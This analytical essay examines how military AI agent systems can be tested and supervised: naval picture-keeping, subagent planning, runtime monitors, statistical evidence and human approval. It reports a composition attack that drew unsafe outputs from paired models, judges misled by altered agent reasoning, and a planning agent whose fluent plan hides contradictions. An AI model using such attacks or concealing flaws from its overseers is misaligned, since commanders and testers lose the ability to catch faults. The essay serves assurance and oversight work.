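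### A shared picture at sea

In one of Richard and colleagues' five scenarios, a group of warships shares a common operating picture, a map of the known vessels and aircraft around them. An agent maintains the picture and, when it detects a gap, decides whether to query a ship's radar, a patrol aircraft, a submarine's sonar or an ally's reports.

Suppose testers want to know how much radar jamming reduces the accuracy of the picture. Without jamming, the agent takes 80 per cent of its identifications from the ships' radar, which is right 95 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent from the ally's reports, which are right 85 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 93 per cent. Jamming reduces the radar's accuracy to 90 per cent, and the agent responds by taking only 20 per cent of its identifications from radar and 80 per cent from the ally. Its overall accuracy drops to 86 per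 cent.

Jamming directly caused four points of the seven-point loss in accuracy, and the agent's decision to switch sources caused the other three. If the agent had kept its original mix of sources, its accuracy would have been 89 per cent. Testers can separate the two effects only if the system records which source supplied each identification. Otherwise, they might attribute the whole loss to jamming. An agent with different memories might choose a different mix, so the result may not apply to the next ship.

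The agent's memory also causes a problem when the watch changes. If the agent has inferred from a vessel's slow, looping course that it is a fishing boat, the incoming officer sees the words "fishing boat" and can't tell whether somebody saw nets or the agent inferred the label. The agent may then treat its own inference as a fact when it interprets the vessel's next turn. On the Vincennes, the label "F-14" similarly gained credibility as it passed from one person to another.

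The usual rules require new tests when someone declares a change to the software. Here nobody has changed the software, so the old test results remain officially valid even though the agent's memory has changed since the tests. The navy could return the agent to the state its testers examined by wiping its memory at every change of watch, but this would remove the continuity between watches, which is one of the main reasons for having the agent.

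### One plan from three subagents

In another scenario, a planning agent receives a campaign objective and develops options over a long period. It delegates supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents, then combines their work.

Suppose the supply subagent assumes that a brigade will stay at a port until Thursday, while the strike subagent has the same brigade firing from a ridge on Wednesday. The collection subagent has sent the only available drone somewhere else. Each subagent could pass a test of its own task. The contradiction appears only when the planning agent combines the three results, and that agent may write a fluent plan that hides it. In a human staff, the supply officer and the strike planner would probably have noticed the contradiction by talking to each other.

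Testing whole teams is difficult because the number of possible teams grows quickly. Three subagents with four versions each can form 64 teams, and ten can form more than a million. Testing subagents separately is not a reliable substitute, because a team can be unsafe even when each member has passed its own safety tests. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose that combination deliberately, so the figure doesn't predict how often a military team would fail.

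Two headquarters that give the planning agent the same objective may get different plans, and both plans could be good. A tester who scores one of them learns very little about the range of plans the agent might produce.

### Claims narrow enough to test

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published record doesn't support broad claims about a whole agent system, and they propose ten narrower ones. For the naval agent, a narrow claim that testers can check might be that in one sea area, with six named sources and no jamming, it reports within ten minutes 95 per cent of ships that switch off their identification signals. This applies to a headquarters the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driverless car is designed to operate. The weakness of this approach in war is that an enemy will try to push the system outside its domain. A commander also needs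 to be told when that has happened.

Some of the narrow claims concern the steps an agent takes as well as its answer. People can check only a limited number of runs, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. In the first benchmark that compared such judges with human experts, none did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues sensibly advise using such judges to find runs that deserve a closer look rather than to certify a system.

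Runtime constraints are a stronger remedy for a small number of dangerous actions. A separate program checks each action before the agent carries it out, much as runtime assurance checks a learned controller's commands in an F-16. In another of the scenarios, an agent reassigns units as their status changes. One of its proposals would move the main attacking force's protecting unit an hour before the attack. A tester who sorts proposals by type would see no difference between this and moving a repair team. A constraint could block any transfer of a protecting unit unless a named officer has approved it.

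Such a rule works only if someone has thought of the danger and can define it precisely. "Do not weaken the attack" is too vague for a program to enforce. The guidebook also warns that a monitor adds new ways to fail. Testers must show that the monitor recognises trouble in time, that the handover works, and that whatever takes over can do the job. If a person takes over, testers must also consider that person's fatigue and attention.

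### Measuring variation and letting evidence expire

Before testers can tell whether an agent has changed, they need to know how much it normally varies. Richard and colleagues recommend running the same task repeatedly with the same model, tools and starting memory. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of such runs. If it later succeeds in only 16 of 20, it may not have changed, because an unchanged agent would do that badly or worse about 13 per cent of the time. If it succeeds in only 160 of 200, chance is not a plausible explanation. Many researchers skip this step, and Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

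The runs must also be independent, or there will seem to be more evidence than there is. Suppose testers carry out 300 runs without a failure, in ten groups of 30, and every run in a group starts from the same memory. If the correlation between runs in a group is *ρ*, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is roughly

300 / (1 + 29*ρ*)

With *ρ* at 0.5, this is about 19. Three hundred independent successes would rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent, but 19 would rule out only rates above about 15 per cent.

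Richard and colleagues want test evidence to expire under conditions that officials define in advance, with a named person or office responsible for whatever remains uncertain. A new tool, a new subagent or a measured change in behaviour could invalidate the evidence. Testers could detect a change in behaviour by keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, giving it some of the same inputs as the agent in service, and comparing the two. Medical regulators already approve some software changes in advance, and a similar plan could allow minor updates without a full retest.

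Retesting an agent when it has changed enough is better than retesting on a fixed date, which would be too late for an agent that changed in a week and needlessly early for one that hadn't changed in a year. But nobody has worked out how much change should count. A strict threshold would trigger constant retesting, while a loose one would let the agent drift. If the threshold keeps adjusting to recent behaviour, a slow decline may also come to count as normal.

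Expiry would also conflict with the Department of War's plan to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, since a new model is a clear reason to doubt old evidence. Suppose testers run 50 scenarios 200 times each for every release, and a person needs 15 minutes to check the path each run takes. The 10,000 runs would take 2,500 hours to check, or about 16 people working full-time for a month. After its cuts, the Pentagon's main independent test office has places for 46 people. Checking only a sample would reduce the work but make rare failures harder to find.

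### The person who approves

Agent Network's central promise is that commanders will make the decisions. That depends on supervisability, the one group of assumptions that Richard and colleagues identify but do not assess. They explain that assessing it requires experiments with people, which were outside their review, and that nobody can judge whether an officer trusts an agent too much without first measuring how reliable the agent is. Both reasons are fair, but without that assessment their ten claims are little help in judging the promise that matters most politically.

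Human supervision of an AI agent that reassigns military units could fail. The agent produces recommendations at its own pace, so the supervising officer has the least time to check each one when the fighting is heaviest. Officers approve more recommendations as the agent improves, but they also approve more when they stop checking. If the agent is right 99 per cent of the time, an officer who checks perfectly will approve 99 per cent of its recommendations and one who checks nothing will approve them all, a one-point difference that is hard to see in a busy headquarters.

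Richard and colleagues suggest recording which recommendations people reject and why. Planting wrong recommendations during exercises, as researchers did with radiologists reading mammograms, would be more informative.

### The cost of slow testing

In the Department of War's January strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to eliminate where they slow fielding, and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him calling such barriers "operational risks".

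There is a serious argument for deploying new agents quickly. If a new agent would warn a ship of an attack sooner than the old one, sailors may die during testing. Keeping the old version in service is also a decision, and its faults continue to do harm.

Suppose the agent in service misses 4 per cent of important enemy movements. A new version will miss 2 per cent, unless it has a hidden fault, in which case it will miss 30 per cent. If the chance of a hidden fault is *q*, the expected miss rate of the new version is

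2 + 28*q* per cent

Fielding it immediately is better on average only if *q* is below one in 14, or about 7 per cent. So the case for speed depends on a number that officials can hardly estimate without testing. The average also leaves out the danger that an enemy will find the fault first and exploit it everywhere at once.

The strategy requires officials to track how quickly the Pentagon deploys AI, how much people use it and its effect on missions. The first two are easy to measure, but an agent with a hidden fault could score well on both. The effect on missions is a better indicator, but it is hard to determine in wartime because nobody knows what would have happened without the agent.

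The Army's cyber command has taken a more gradual approach. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, keeps a human in the loop for all of the agents' work while his staff decide which tasks the agents could eventually do alone. This resembles the proposal to promote machines like trainee doctors, and it gets agents into use early without relying on them fully. But his staff retrain the agents when they find problems, so an agent's earlier record becomes weaker evidence of how it will perform. The method works best when mistakes are frequent enough to learn from and do little harm, as may be the case in routine network defence. It suits targeting less well, because an agent could go months without a serious error and then contribute to a strike on the wrong building.
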